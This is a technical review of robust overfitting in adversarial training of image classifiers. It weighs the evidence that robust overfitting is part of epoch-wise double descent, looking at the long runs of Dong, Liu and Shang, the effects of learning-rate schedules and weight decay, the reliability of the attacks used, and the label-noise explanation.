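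Unlike the other methods, training with extra images did not lead to severe robust overfitting in Rice and colleagues' experiments, but robust test error fluctuated over a range of almost 10 points even after training error had levelled off. The 40.2% comes from choosing the best epoch on the test set, which makes the result look too good when the error fluctuates this much. It is still a much larger improvement than any other method gave, and later work has improved on it with more data and larger networks.

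Early stopping can also reduce accuracy on clean images. In the logged run above, the checkpoint with the lowest robust error misclassified 18.9% of clean test images, compared with 16.7% at the end of training. Dong and colleagues point out this trade-off and list later methods designed to outperform early stopping, including averaging the weights during training. The conclusion that nothing beats early stopping alone therefore applies only to the methods that Rice and colleagues tried in 2020.

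### The argument from network width

Rice and colleagues noted that robust overfitting seemed to contradict double descent, since longer training also adds complexity. To investigate, they trained Wide ResNets with width factors from 1 to 20 under the standard schedule and compared their final robust error.

Over width, the curve showed double descent. Final robust error rose and then fell again, with the turn at a width factor of about 5. It was 51.4% at a width factor of 10 and 48.8% at 20, the largest network that fitted on their hardware. Over time, every network overfitted. Even at a width factor of 20, robust error reached 41.8% during the run and then climbed by seven points. (The paper gives the depth of these networks as 28, but the released code builds them with a depth of 34, so they may not match the WRN-28 networks in later experiments exactly.)

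They called the two phenomena separate because of this contrast. They were more cautious in the abstract, where they wrote that double descent curves occur in adversarial training but "fail to explain the observed overfitting".

The width sweep is good evidence that width and training time are not interchangeable, at least within 200 epochs. Suppose both raised a single quantity, complexity, and test error depended only on that. The network with width factor 20 finishes its run beyond the peak in the width curve, so its robust error would have peaked earlier in training and then fallen before epoch 200. Rice and colleagues report no such fall.

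Robust overfitting could still be related to epoch-wise double descent. Heckel and Yilmaz also concluded that width and training time act through different mechanisms in ordinary training, where a second descent over time does occur. Such a difference therefore does not rule out a second descent in adversarial training.

The double descent over width may be partly a product of robust overfitting. Final robust error equals the error at the best checkpoint plus the rise that follows it. Rice and colleagues write that the best checkpoint kept improving as networks grew. If it improved with every increase in width, final error could have gone up only because the later rise became larger. The peak at middle widths would then be where robust overfitting raised error the most relative to the benefit of a larger network.

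### Whether 200 epochs could have shown a second descent

After 110 epochs, the logged ResNet-18 still had a robust training error of 36%, whereas the analogy with ordinary training puts the peak near zero error. Rice and colleagues note that, in the width sweep, the second descent began well before the networks could interpolate the attacked training set. The analogy therefore puts the peak over width in the wrong place, which leaves no reliable way to predict when a peak over time would come. The sweep also did not follow networks past interpolation, so it could not provide the strongest evidence against a second descent over time.

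In the linear model of Heckel and Yilmaz, progress on a slowly learned feature depends on the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. The runs use a learning rate of 0.1 for the first 100 epochs, 0.01 for the next 50 and 0.001 for the last 50. By this measure, the 200 epochs are equivalent to about 106 at the initial rate, and the second half contributes fewer than six of those. Matching 200 epochs at a constant rate of 0.1 would take another 9,450 epochs at the final rate.

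This calculation shows how a feature that the network learns slowly could remain mostly unlearned at epoch 200, even though the error curves have levelled off. It is not a forecast, because the linear model leaves out the random movement of the weights. Smaller steps reduce that movement too, which is why robust training error in the logged run fell much faster after the cut than just before it.

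The 500-epoch schedule provides the paper's best evidence against a second descent. Its learning rate never went below 0.01, and by the same measure it was equivalent to 275 epochs at the initial rate, more than twice the figure for the standard run. Robust error still rose after its minimum, and Rice and colleagues report no later fall. But they ran this schedule only on the ResNet-18. Since medium-sized networks can lack a second descent even in ordinary training, one smaller network's failure to recover is weak evidence about larger ones. The width sweep included much larger networks, but only under the standard 200-epoch schedule.

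Rice and colleagues showed that longer training was harmful over the lengths people used in practice, which was enough to justify early stopping. None of their experiments combined a large network, a learning rate that stayed high and a run of many hundreds of epochs. Dong and colleagues call the separation of the two phenomena "not the complete picture", based on runs of more than 1,000 epochs at a fixed learning rate.

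## The thousand-epoch runs of Dong, Liu and Shang

Dong and colleagues ran adversarial training for 1,000 epochs, often without lowering the learning rate. With large enough networks, robust test error usually fell, rose and then fell again. The main exception was a run with sudden cuts in the learning rate, the kind of schedule under which Rice and colleagues had first reported robust overfitting.

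### Set-up and cost

Dong, Liu and Shang trained on CIFAR-10 against the same attack as in 2020, PGD-10 with a radius of 8/255 and steps of 2/255, and also used it to measure robust test error. Their default network was WRN-28-5, which has about 9 million weights. Its width factor is close to the one at which final robust error peaked in the 2020 width sweep, so the network was not unusually large.

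The optimisation was different. With stochastic gradient descent (SGD), Dong, Liu and Shang kept the learning rate at 0.1 except when testing a schedule. They also used Adam with a constant learning rate of 0.0001, which was the default in the 2021 version of the paper because it needed little tuning. They used no weight decay, whereas Rice and colleagues had set it to 0.0005. These choices mostly follow Nakkiran and colleagues, who had already found epoch-wise double descent with them in ordinary training. Copying them gave a second descent a good chance of appearing, but it also made the setup less like the one in which the dispute began.

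Each weight update takes about eleven forward and backward passes, so a run of 1,000 epochs requires about as much computation as 11,000 epochs of ordinary training, nearly three times the 4,000 that Nakkiran and colleagues used. At the speed of the ResNet-18 run that Rice and colleagues logged, the 1,000 epochs would take almost four days.

To save time, Dong and colleagues ran many of their side experiments on a random sample of 5,000 training images, a tenth of the full set. These include the ones on network width, perturbation radius, image quality and the number of attack steps. With batches of 128, an epoch on the sample has about 40 weight updates instead of 391. A run of 1,000 epochs makes about half as many updates as a standard 200-epoch run on all 50,000 images, but uses each image five times as often. A second descent in such a run would therefore more likely come from repeating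 the same images than from the total amount of optimisation.

### Width, architecture and sample size

In their most detailed width experiment, Dong, Liu and Shang trained Wide ResNets on the 5,000 images with Adam. They included width factors below 1, and as low as 1/8 in one experiment, which give a network fewer channels than the basic design. Robust test error fell throughout the run for small networks. For medium ones it fell and then rose, and for large ones it fell, rose and fell again. They describe the double descent as becoming gradually more complete as the network grew.

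Nakkiran and colleagues had found the same order in ordinary training, and this match is some of the best evidence that the two phenomena are related. A random fluctuation or a fault in one run would be unlikely to reproduce it. The order may also explain why the 500-epoch run by Rice and colleagues showed no recovery, since a network can be large enough for robust overfitting but too small for a second descent.

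The size of the sample complicates this comparison. According to the hypothesis of Nakkiran and colleagues, the course of test error depends on how many examples a training procedure can fit relative to how many it has. If a network can fit at most 20,000 attacked images, it can easily fit a sample of 5,000, and the hypothesis predicts a second descent. The same network falls well short of fitting the full 50,000, so test error should fall without rising first. A network wide enough to show a second descent on the sample may therefore be too narrow to show one on the full training set.

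Dong and colleagues addressed this by varying the number of training images, with both SGD and Adam. More images reduced the area under the error curve but did not change its shape much, which makes the results on the sample more credible for the networks they compared. These tests do not establish how wide a network must be to show a second descent on all 50,000 images, because ten times as much data could change whether a network near the minimum width shows one.

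They also compared three architectures of similar size:

| Network | Weights | Second descent |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-5 | 9.13 million | yes |
| Pre-activation ResNet-18 | 11.17 million | yes |
| VGG-11 | 9.23 million | yes, but later |

VGG-11 is an older design without the shortcut connections of the other two. It has about the same number of weights as WRN-28-5, so the number of weights cannot explain the delay. Dong, Liu and Shang attribute the delay to the network's "inferior performance". In their shorter runs of 160 epochs, VGG-19, a deeper network of the same family, reached a best robust error of 57.8% under AutoAttack, against 52.7% for the ResNet-18. Inferior performance barely explains how the delay arises, but a network that takes longer to fit the attacked training images should also reach each later stage of the curve later. The same prediction follows from the hypothesis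 of Nakkiran and colleagues, which is based on what a network has fitted rather than how many weights it has.

The ResNet-18 result suggests that network size alone does not explain why the 500-epoch run in 2020 showed no second descent, because that run used the same network. The 2020 run also used weight decay and a falling learning rate.

### The schedule without a second descent

Besides the constant rate, Dong and colleagues tried three schedules over 1,000 epochs. Piecewise decay started at 0.1 and divided the rate by ten at epochs 100 and 500. Cosine decay lowered it smoothly from 0.1 to zero. The cyclic schedule raised it from zero to 0.2 over the first 400 epochs and lowered it back to zero over the remaining 600. A second descent occurred with the cosine and cyclic schedules but not with piecewise decay.

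They suggest that the second descent under piecewise decay "might be delayed" because the learning rate is so small late in training. One rough way to check this is to add up the learning rate over all the epochs of a run, since this sum governs progress on a slowly learned feature in the linear model of Heckel and Yilmaz. The table includes two runs from 2020 for comparison:

| Run | Epochs | Summed learning rate | Second descent |
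|---|---|---|---|
| Standard schedule, 2020 | 200 | 10.55 | no |
| Piecewise decay, 2021 | 1,000 | 14.5 | no |
| Multiple decay, 2020 | 500 | 27.5 | no |
| Cosine, 2021 | 1,000 | 50 | yes |
| Cyclic, 2021 | 1,000 | 100 | yes |
| Constant rate, 2021 | 1,000 | 100 | yes |

The piecewise run had five times as many epochs as the standard 2020 run but only 37% more summed learning rate, so by this measure it was hardly a long run. It had accumulated 10 of its total of 14.5 by epoch 100. Every run with a second descent had a sum at least three times as large as that total.

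The table is consistent with a delay but does not prove one. The sum ignores the random movement of the weights from one batch to the next, which is stronger at a high learning rate. Strong random movement can carry a network from one region of weights to another where it generalises better. At a low rate, the network may stay in the first region however long training continues, and the second descent would then never occur under piecewise decay.

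Extending the piecewise run to decide between these possibilities would be impractical. For its learning rates to sum to 50, as they do in the cosine run, it would need another 35,500 epochs at the final rate of 0.001. That would take more than four months at the ResNet-18's logged speed.

A more practical test would keep the first learning-rate cut, from 0.1 to 0.01 at epoch 100, and omit the second. The sum of the learning rates over epochs would then reach 50 after 4,100 epochs, which would take about 16 days on the full training set or a day and a half on 5,000 images. A run at a constant rate on the same images would serve as the control. If robust error fell again in the control but had not done so by epoch 4,100 in the test run, the idea of a delay would be much harder to defend.

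The cosine and cyclic schedules both end with a learning rate near zero, and lowering the rate can reduce test error simply by reducing jitter. This could explain part of the late fall in error under these schedules. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because robust error rose towards the end when Rice and colleagues used a cosine schedule over 200 epochs. Still, the runs at a constant rate are better evidence, because the learning rate doesn't change during their second descent.

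Dong and colleagues conclude that the schedule experiments further demonstrate the connection between robust overfitting and epoch-wise double descent. That is fair for the two smooth schedules, but the piecewise result does not support it. Sudden learning-rate cuts made robust overfitting so visible, yet after 1,000 epochs with such cuts, robust error had not come down again. A delayed second descent is a plausible explanation, but it was proposed after the result.

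### Weight decay

The piecewise run also used no weight decay, so it does not simply extend the 2020 experiment. Weight decay changes the effective learning rate in networks with normalisation.

In these networks, normalisation rescales the output of many layers to a standard size. Multiplying the weights of such a layer by a positive constant then makes no difference to the loss. The gradient therefore has no component along the weights themselves, and an ordinary gradient step always makes them longer, by Pythagoras' theorem:

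$$w\cdot\nabla L(w)=0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \|w-\eta\nabla L(w)\|^2=\|w\|^2+\eta^2\,\|\nabla L(w)\|^2$$

Here w stands for the weights of one such layer, L for the loss and η for the learning rate. Only the direction of w affects the network's predictions. Doubling the length of w halves the gradient and also halves how far a step of a given size turns w, so the effective learning rate falls to a quarter.

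Weight decay offsets this growth. Without weight decay, the effective learning rate falls as the weights grow, even though the nominal rate stays at 0.1. Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, complicates the formula but should not reverse this trend.

This may explain why error rose even in the runs with a constant learning rate. In the 2020 log, where weight decay was on, the gap between training and test error opened only after the learning rate was cut from 0.1. Without weight decay, the effective learning rate could drift by itself below the threshold where Rice and colleagues suspected robust overfitting starts. If so, removing weight decay changed the conditions for both the rise in error and the second descent.

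It also makes the summed learning rates less comparable than they look. Weights grow fastest when the rate is high, so the constant-rate run loses more of its effective rate than the piecewise run. The real gap between the two runs is probably smaller than the gap between their summed rates, 100 and 14.5, and it may be quite different from the gap between either run and the 2020 runs.

Weight decay could also work against a second descent by limiting how closely the network fits the attacked training images. Rice and colleagues found that strong weight decay kept their network from fitting these images well, so if a second descent requires a close fit, it might never happen. The standard value of 0.0005 was too weak to prevent robust overfitting, but it might still prevent a recovery. A run of 1,000 epochs at a constant learning rate of 0.1 with weight decay on would separate its effect from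 that of the schedule.

The long runs therefore show that a rise resembling the one reported in 2020 can be followed by a fall when the learning rate stays high for longer and there is no weight decay. They do not establish that the 2020 rise was the early part of a double descent under the original training conditions.

### How low the second descent goes

For the standard radius of 8/255, Dong and colleagues present the long runs as plotted curves. They don't state the epoch at which the second descent begins or the robust error at either minimum, so there is no published number for comparing the end of a long run with an early-stopped network. The plots use a five-epoch moving average, which removes jitter but could not create a lasting fall in error.

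They do compare the two minima at a smaller radius. Using the sample of 5,000 images, they varied the radius from zero, which is ordinary training, upwards. At zero there was no double descent. It appeared as the radius grew and became more severe. At around 4/255, the second minimum was as good as the first "or even better", and they took this as a sign that longer training can still help. (Their general settings specify an attack of 8/255 for evaluation, but they treat a radius of zero as ordinary training judged by standard error, so the attack at test time probably matched the radius used in training.)

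Image quality had a similar effect. They estimated each training image's quality by adversarially training a ResNet-18 ten times and averaging the probability that the best checkpoints gave to the correct label of the unattacked image. They then drew training samples with different quality limits. Double descent became more severe as quality fell, and with fairly high-quality images the second minimum was about as good as the first.

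The second minimum matched or beat the first when the rise before it was mild. Stephenson and Lee found a similar pattern in ordinary training, where it was best to stop at the end of the run with a little label noise, and at the first minimum with more. If a larger perturbation radius acts like more label noise, as Dong and colleagues propose, then 4/255 could lie in the range where training to the end is best, and 8/255 beyond it. Dong and colleagues do not claim that the second minimum was as low as the first at 8/255.

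Even at 4/255, the benefit of a long run may be small. In a related experiment at this radius, Dong, Liu and Shang plotted only the best checkpoint of each run, explaining that the final one had a similar error. Stopping early would therefore have gained little there. Training for 1,000 epochs would also have gained little if the first minimum was already close to the run's best error.

A long run also has to be compared with short runs that use a better learning-rate schedule. In the log from Rice and colleagues, cutting the learning rate from 0.1 lowered robust error by more than six points. A network kept at 0.1 misses that improvement. To match the short run, a second descent would have to lower robust error by the same amount, plus whatever the network had lost to robust overfitting in between. The networks and the weight decay differ, so the exact figures will not carry over, but the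 gap is probably large.

Dong, Liu and Shang's own short runs are a suitable benchmark for the longer ones. They trained WRN-28-5 on all 50,000 images for 160 epochs, using weight decay and cutting the learning rate at epochs 80 and 120. Under AutoAttack, the network's robust error was 50.2% at the best checkpoint and 57.1% at the end. When they replaced the copied labels with ones based on a trained network's predictions, the best error was 48.5% and the final error 48.9%. Under the same attack, a 1,000-epoch run would need an error below 50.2% to be worth choosing over early stopping, and below 48.5% over relabelling. Both alternatives also take much less compute, even though relabelling requires training a network beforehand.

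### Reliance on PGD-10

Dong and colleagues list PGD-10 as the only attack for measuring robust error in the long runs. Long training can enlarge a network's logits until PGD fails in the way Croce and Hein described. Weight decay normally restrains this growth, so the failure is worth checking for in long runs without weight decay.

If PGD stopped finding damaging perturbations, the measured error would fall, which would look like a second descent on a plot. Because the same attack supplies the training examples, the network would also be training on nearly clean images and could lose robustness while its measured error fell.

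The short runs give some reassurance. These are the robust errors of the ResNet-18 with ordinary adversarial training, measured with attacks that work in different ways:

| Attack | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with 1,000 steps | 49.4% | 57.0% | 7.6 points |
| AutoAttack | 52.7% | 58.6% | 5.9 points |
| Square Attack | 46.5% | 51.1% | 4.6 points |
| RayS | 44.2% | 48.4% | 4.1 points |

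Robust error rose clearly under two attacks that don't use gradients, Square Attack and RayS, the latter of which uses only the predicted class. Robust overfitting in these runs is therefore not an artifact of gradient-based attacks. The gap between PGD and AutoAttack was also smaller at the final checkpoint than at the best one, but it should have grown if PGD had been becoming less effective against the network.

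However, these networks were trained with weight decay and only to epoch 160, during the rise, so they cannot show whether PGD remained reliable through several hundred more epochs without weight decay. In long runs at a radius of 4/255, Dong and colleagues also varied the number of PGD steps used to generate the training examples. The curves hardly changed except for an extremely narrow network, but this does not test the attack that measured the error.

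Running AutoAttack after every epoch would take a lot of compute, but three saved networks would be enough: one from the first minimum, one from the top of the rise and one from the end. If AutoAttack found a lower error at the end than at the top, the second descent would be real. Comparing the end with the first minimum would also show whether the extra training had improved robustness.

Without that check, the case for a second descent rests on how often it appeared. It occurred with two optimisers, three architectures and several schedules, and it was more complete in wider networks, as results from ordinary training had led researchers to expect. A failing attack could in principle produce the same pattern, since larger networks may also become more confident. That seems less likely than a real second descent, but Dong, Liu and Shang could have made the case much stronger with a few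 AutoAttack results.

### From double descent to label noise

The paper changed its emphasis between versions. The 2021 title began with "Double Descent in Adversarial Training" and mentioned label noise only in the subtitle. When the paper appeared at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2022, its title was *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* and no longer mentioned double descent.

The text changed in the same direction. In 2021, Dong, Liu and Shang concluded that robust overfitting and epoch-wise double descent "are in fact the same phenomena", and they presented their relabelling method as a way to mitigate double descent. They also expected existing theories of double descent to carry over readily to adversarial training. They open the 2022 abstract with the claim that label noise exists in adversarial training, and use it to explain why robust overfitting is so common and why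 it depends on the perturbation radius and the quality of the data. They mention double descent in one sentence, where they write that the label-noise account "aligns well" with their observations of it.

In their slides for the 2022 conference, Dong and colleagues still described robust overfitting as "in fact an early part of a double descent". This had been their main finding, but they now used it as one piece of support for a different argument.

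The newer argument depends much less on the long runs. Label noise could make robust error rise whether or not the error later falls, and the relabelling method only has to prevent the rise. The tests of that method lasted 160 epochs and included AutoAttack, so their results would hold even if the second descent were an artefact of PGD.

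## Other evidence from very long training

No other group appears to have published a second descent in robust test error during adversarial training. A limited search of work up to late 2026 found no independent attempt, successful or not, to repeat the 1,000-epoch runs. The remaining evidence comes from long runs done for other purposes.

*Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* has the closest set-up. It adversarially trains a pre-activation ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for up to 1,000 epochs, against PGD-10 at a radius of 8/255. One version lowers the learning rate during the run and another keeps it at 0.1, with the usual weight decay of 0.0005. The constant-rate version has the settings needed to test whether a second descent can occur with weight decay, which Dong and colleagues left out. However, these runs were meant to check an explanation of robust overfitting, not to attempt a replication.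 The 1,000 epochs took about three days and 14 hours, so computing time should not prevent a replication.

### 800 epochs without extra data

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 for 400 and 800 epochs as a baseline for a different experiment. This network has about four times as many weights as the WRN-28-5 that Dong and colleagues used. They trained it with TRADES, weight decay and a cyclic learning-rate schedule, and averaged the weights over the course of training. These are its robust errors under AutoAttack:

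| Length of run | Epoch of best checkpoint | Robust error, best | Robust error, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 epochs | 86 | 45.4% | 55.1% |
| 800 epochs | 88 | 46.9% | 55.4% |

Doubling the length of the run did not improve the final network, and early stopping still did better by more than eight points. This is the best evidence so far that a long run is unlikely to help under fairly standard conditions, because the experiment combines a large network, hundreds of epochs and a strong attack.

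This run is weaker evidence against even a small second descent. The published figures cover only the best and final checkpoints, so robust error could have peaked above 55.4% and then come down a little. The run also made fewer weight updates than 800 epochs suggests, because Wang and colleagues used batches of 2,048 images. That gives about 24 updates per epoch and 20,000 in total. The standard 200-epoch run of Rice and colleagues makes about 78,000, and 1,000 epochs on the full training set with batches of 128 make about 390,000.

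In a similar 400-epoch run with batches of 512, training loss approached zero only in the last few epochs, when robust test error was nine points above its minimum. If test error peaks near the point where a network fits its attacked training set, as the analogy with ordinary training suggests, this run ended close to the peak, so it is not strong evidence against a later fall in test error.

### Long runs on generated images

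In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues added images from a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by removing noise step by step. They used a model trained only on CIFAR-10, so the new images required no outside data. With 20 million of these images, longer training kept lowering the final robust error under AutoAttack, from 36.2% after 400 epochs to 34.4% after 800, 32.9% after 1,600 and 32.7% after 2,400. The best checkpoint came near the end of every run, and using it instead of the final one changed robust error by at most 0.3 points.

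Each epoch in these runs consists of 50,000 images, 10,000 original and 40,000 generated, rather than a full pass through the data. Over 2,400 epochs, the network trains on each original image about 480 times and each generated image about five times. In the 400-epoch run, it trains on each generated image less than once on average.

Wang and colleagues also varied the number of generated images while keeping the run at 400 epochs. For the rows below that include generated images, 70% of each epoch's images were generated. The number of times each one appeared follows from that share:

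| Different generated images | Average uses of each | Robust error, best | Robust error, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 45.6% | 54.7% |
| 50,000 | 280 | 44.3% | 51.2% |
| 100,000 | 140 | 41.2% | 46.6% |
| 200,000 | 70 | 40.1% | 40.9% |
| 500,000 | 28 | 37.2% | 37.2% |
| 1 million | 14 | 36.7% | 36.5% |

Each original image appeared about 120 times in every run with generated data, yet robust overfitting ranged from severe to absent. The runs differed in how often the network saw the same generated images, and therefore in how varied the training set was. The table cannot separate the effects of repetition and variety because the number of draws was fixed.

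Repetition matters because a network that sees an image hundreds of times has many chances to learn its accidental details. If it rarely sees the same image twice, a detail learned from one batch lowers the loss on the next only if it helps on different images. If no image ever repeats, each batch is a new sample from the generator, and the loss on it before the update is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss on the generator's images. Training error therefore can't keep falling while error on new images from the same generator rises.

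Steady improvement over 2,400 epochs is therefore not a second descent, because test error never rose before it, but it isn't evidence against one either. Under the hypothesis that Nakkiran and colleagues proposed for ordinary training, test error should fall throughout, because 20 million attacked images are probably far more than the network can fit. The experiment shows that long adversarial training can be worthwhile when data are plentiful, whereas the 1,000-epoch runs concern what happens when a network keeps training on the same small dataset.

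### Activation functions and the late rise

The shape of the robust error curve also depends on the network's activation function, the nonlinear function applied to each neuron's input. The usual choice, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1. Smooth activation functions have slopes that change gradually. Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, measured how sharply the slope changes using the function's largest second derivative, which they call curvature. SiLU, for instance, which multiplies its input x by 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), has a curvature of 0.5.

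They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with the standard 2020 schedule and measured robust error using PGD with 20 steps and five restarts:

| Activation | Curvature | Robust training error, final | Robust test error, best | Robust test error, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiSHT | 2.0 | 7.7% | 49.7% | 52.8% |
| ReLU | undefined | 17.5% | 48.9% | 50.8% |
| GELU | 0.8 | 34.6% | 49.9% | 50.7% |
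| SiLU | 0.5 | 43.9% | 50.6% | 51.1% |

The late rise in robust test error was 3.1 points with LiSHT and 0.5 with SiLU, but the final network was no more robust with SiLU than with ReLU. SiLU's curve was flatter mainly because the network fit the attacked training images much less closely and its best checkpoint was worse. On CIFAR-100, SiLU did improve the final network, which had a robust error of 75.7%, compared with 81.2% for ReLU. The best checkpoints were almost equal, at 74.2% for SiLU and 74.1% for ReLU.

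Making the function even flatter can increase robust test error. Singla and colleagues varied a parameter β in the function x/(1 + e^(−βx)), whose curvature is β/2. Lowering β from 10 to 0.5 reduced the gap between robust training and test error from 38.6 points to 1.8. But final robust test error rose from 49.4% to 54.8%, so a small gap is a poor guide to robustness.

A flat curve after 200 epochs could mean that SiLU prevents robust overfitting or only delays it. The baseline runs of Wang and colleagues suggest that SiLU does not prevent it in general. Their WRN-28-10 also used SiLU, and its robust error rose by more than eight points. That network was much larger and they trained it for longer, with a different loss, so the comparison cannot show which of these differences mattered.

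Singla and colleagues write that double descent "does not occur" with low-curvature activations, referring to double descent over network width. Final robust error rose and fell again as they widened a ReLU network, whereas with SiLU it only fell. This is not direct evidence about a second descent over time, but it fits the suspicion that the peak over width comes largely from robust overfitting, since SiLU removed that peak and also nearly removed the late rise in a ResNet-18.

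### Late robustness in ordinary training

Some networks seem to have become robust very late in training without adversarial training. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, call this delayed robustness and regard it as a form of grokking, in which a network starts to do well on new data long after it has fitted its training set. They trained a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images and, as training progressed, measured its accuracy on test images attacked with PGD. Accuracy under attack began to improve after about 10,000 updates and nearly matched clean accuracy after 200,000.

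Humayun and colleagues base their explanation on the fact that a ReLU network is piecewise linear, meaning that it divides the space of possible images into regions and applies a single linear function within each. They estimated how many region boundaries pass close to an image. The number typically fell at first, rose until the network had fitted its training set, and then fell again as the boundaries moved towards the places where the predicted class changes. An image then sits in a large region, so a small perturbation leaves it under the same linear function. They call this pattern a double descent, but it describes the density of boundaries near an image, not test error.

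Humayun and colleagues studied a different setting from robust overfitting. Their network never trains on attacked images, and its late gain in robustness does not follow an earlier rise in robust error. They also used no batch normalisation, and when they added it, the late gain disappeared or came much later. The ResNets in the robust overfitting experiments do use normalisation, so there is little reason to expect the same mechanism there.

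Another concern is that Humayun and colleagues measured robustness with PGD, mostly with ten steps, on networks trained long after they had fit their training sets, in most cases without weight decay. Under these conditions, growing logits can make PGD fail. They report in an appendix that robustness to AutoAttack also increases, which is evidence that PGD did not fail, but they give no numbers in the text. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain survives a strong attack.

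Later evidence is more mixed. In *GrokAlign*, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2025) trained a small convolutional network on 1,024 CIFAR-10 images for 36,000 updates, or about 9,000 epochs with batches of 256. Their team includes all three researchers from the earlier paper. With weight decay alone, accuracy under AutoAttack at a radius of 4/255 declined as training went on. It improved when they added a penalty on the network's Jacobian, the matrix of slopes describing how each logit responds to each pixel.

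Their theory explains why the Jacobian matters. Suppose that the network has no constant terms, so that within one region the logits are simply Jx, where J is the Jacobian and x the image. They call the Jacobian aligned if every row is a multiple of the image itself, which means J = cxᵀ for some vector c. A perturbation δ then changes the logits to

$$J(x+\delta) = c\,\big(\|x\|^2 + x^\top\delta\big)$$

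The bracket is a single number that multiplies every logit, so the predicted class stays the same as long as that number is positive. To make it negative, the perturbation would need a larger Euclidean length than the image. In practice, a perturbation would leave the region long before that, so the size of the regions also matters.

Walker and colleagues argue that ordinary training, even with weight decay, does not keep the Jacobian small enough to align reliably. They used a squared-error loss and a much smaller training set, so their result does not refute the earlier one. But it shows that long ordinary training can make a network less robust, contrary to the "always" in the earlier paper's title.

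A network's sensitivity to small input changes can also follow epoch-wise double descent. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* reports that in ordinary training with 20% noisy labels, run for up to 4,000 epochs, the size of the input Jacobian fell, rose and fell again along with test error. A smaller Jacobian limits the effect of very small perturbations, but it does not guarantee lower error at a radius of 8/255, where the network may respond differently.

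### Graph networks that become more vulnerable

In *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*, Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary training also made graph neural networks more vulnerable. These networks classify each item in a network of connections partly from information about its neighbours. The data were two sets of scientific papers linked by citations, and the attacker could change a number of links equal to between 10% and 40% of the graph's total. The researchers measured accuracy after every epoch. Clean accuracy rose and levelled off, while accuracy under attack rose to a peak and then declined.

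The curve resembles robust overfitting, but the network was not trained adversarially. The decline could come from the network relying more and more on correlations that help on clean data but are easy for an attack to exploit.

Ennadir and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect more vulnerability. For a general network with T layers, they prove that the average over inputs of the largest change an attacker can cause in the output is at most

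$$\gamma = \varepsilon \prod_{i=1}^{T}\Big(2^{t}\,\big\|W_0^{(i)}\big\| + 2^{t+1}\,\big\|W_*^{(i)}\big\|\Big)$$

where ε is the attacker's budget, t the number of epochs, and W₀ and W* the initial weights of a layer and the weights that training converges to. The bound grows with t because the proof allows the distance between the current weights and W* to double at every step. Yet the analysis also assumes that the weights converge to W*, so this distance must eventually shrink. After 100 epochs, the factor for each layer has grown by about 10³⁰, and the bound no longer says anything useful about the actual network.

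The evidence that more epochs made these networks more vulnerable comes from the measured curves, because an upper bound can rise even when the quantity it limits does not. The bound's growth also depends on what is assumed about the loss. When Ennadir and colleagues assume a strongly convex loss, which curves upwards in every direction, a factor that shrinks with training replaces 2ᵗ, and the bound approaches a fixed value.

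## Whether adversarial perturbation acts as label noise

Robust error rises on CIFAR-10 even with the dataset's original labels. Dong and colleagues argue that this happens because a label that is right for a clean image is partly wrong for the attacked version. If so, a network can overfit to this mismatch as it would to flipped labels in ordinary training.

### How a copied label becomes partly wrong

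Dong and colleagues treat the true label of an image as a set of probabilities. If many experts looked at a blurred photograph, 95% might call it a cat, 3% a dog and 2% a deer. The quality of an image is defined as the largest of these probabilities, 0.95 in this example. Dong and colleagues assume that the original labels are correct and that most clean images have a quality close to 1.

An attack makes the image more ambiguous and might change the probabilities to 80%, 15% and 5%. The trainer still copies the label of the clean image. The resulting mismatch is what they call implicit label noise. They measure it by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities p and p′:

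$$\|p-p'\|_{\mathrm{TV}}=\tfrac12\sum_j |p_j-p'_j|$$

In the example, this is half of 0.15 + 0.12 + 0.03, or 0.15.

The distance sets a lower limit on the share of wrong labels. Suppose there are 100 copies of the attacked image, of which 80 are truly cats, 15 dogs and 5 deer, but their labels keep the proportions from before the attack, with 95 cats, 3 dogs and 2 deer. At most 85 copies can have a matching label (80 cats, 3 dogs and 2 deer), so at least 15 labels are wrong. In practice, a training set gives each image a single label, so all 100 copies would be labeled cat and 20 labels would be wrong. Five of those would have been wrong before the attack, and the perturbation accounts for the other 15.

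The most likely class is still "cat", so the attack has not flipped the label. Dong and colleagues looked at attacked versions of the lowest-quality training images and found that they still matched their labels, though they were slightly more ambiguous. They also cite a measurement showing that even the closest pair of CIFAR-10 training images from different classes differs by about 50/255 in some pixel value, far more than the 8/255 by which an attacker may change each value.

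The evidence that attacks shift the label probabilities is indirect. Adversarial examples made against one network often fool others, and people can sometimes see features of another class in them. Dong and colleagues take both facts as signs that the true label distribution has changed. They did not ask a group of people to label attacked images, so the size of the shift in real data is unknown.

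### A lower bound that grows with the radius

Theorem 4.3, in the 2022 version of the paper, relates implicit label noise to the perturbation radius and to image quality. For a clean image x with quality q(x) and a perturbation of Euclidean length ε, the bound has the form

$$\text{label noise} \;\ge\; \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\frac{\sigma_m}{L}\,\big(1-q(x)\big)\;-\;\frac{\varepsilon^2}{4}\,\sigma_M$$

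The factor 1 − q(x) is the ambiguity of the clean image. L is the fastest rate at which the true probability of the labelled class changes with distance. σ_m and σ_M are the smallest and largest curvatures of that probability in any direction within distance ε of the image. When ε is small, the last term matters little, so the bound grows in proportion to both ε and the ambiguity. If the constants are the same, an image with a quality of 0.90 has about ten times the bound of one with a quality of 0.99.

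The theorem assumes an ideal attack, which lowers the true probability of the labelled class as far as possible. PGD instead lowers the probability that the current network assigns to that class. The theorem therefore applies to real training only to the extent that PGD also lowers the true probability.

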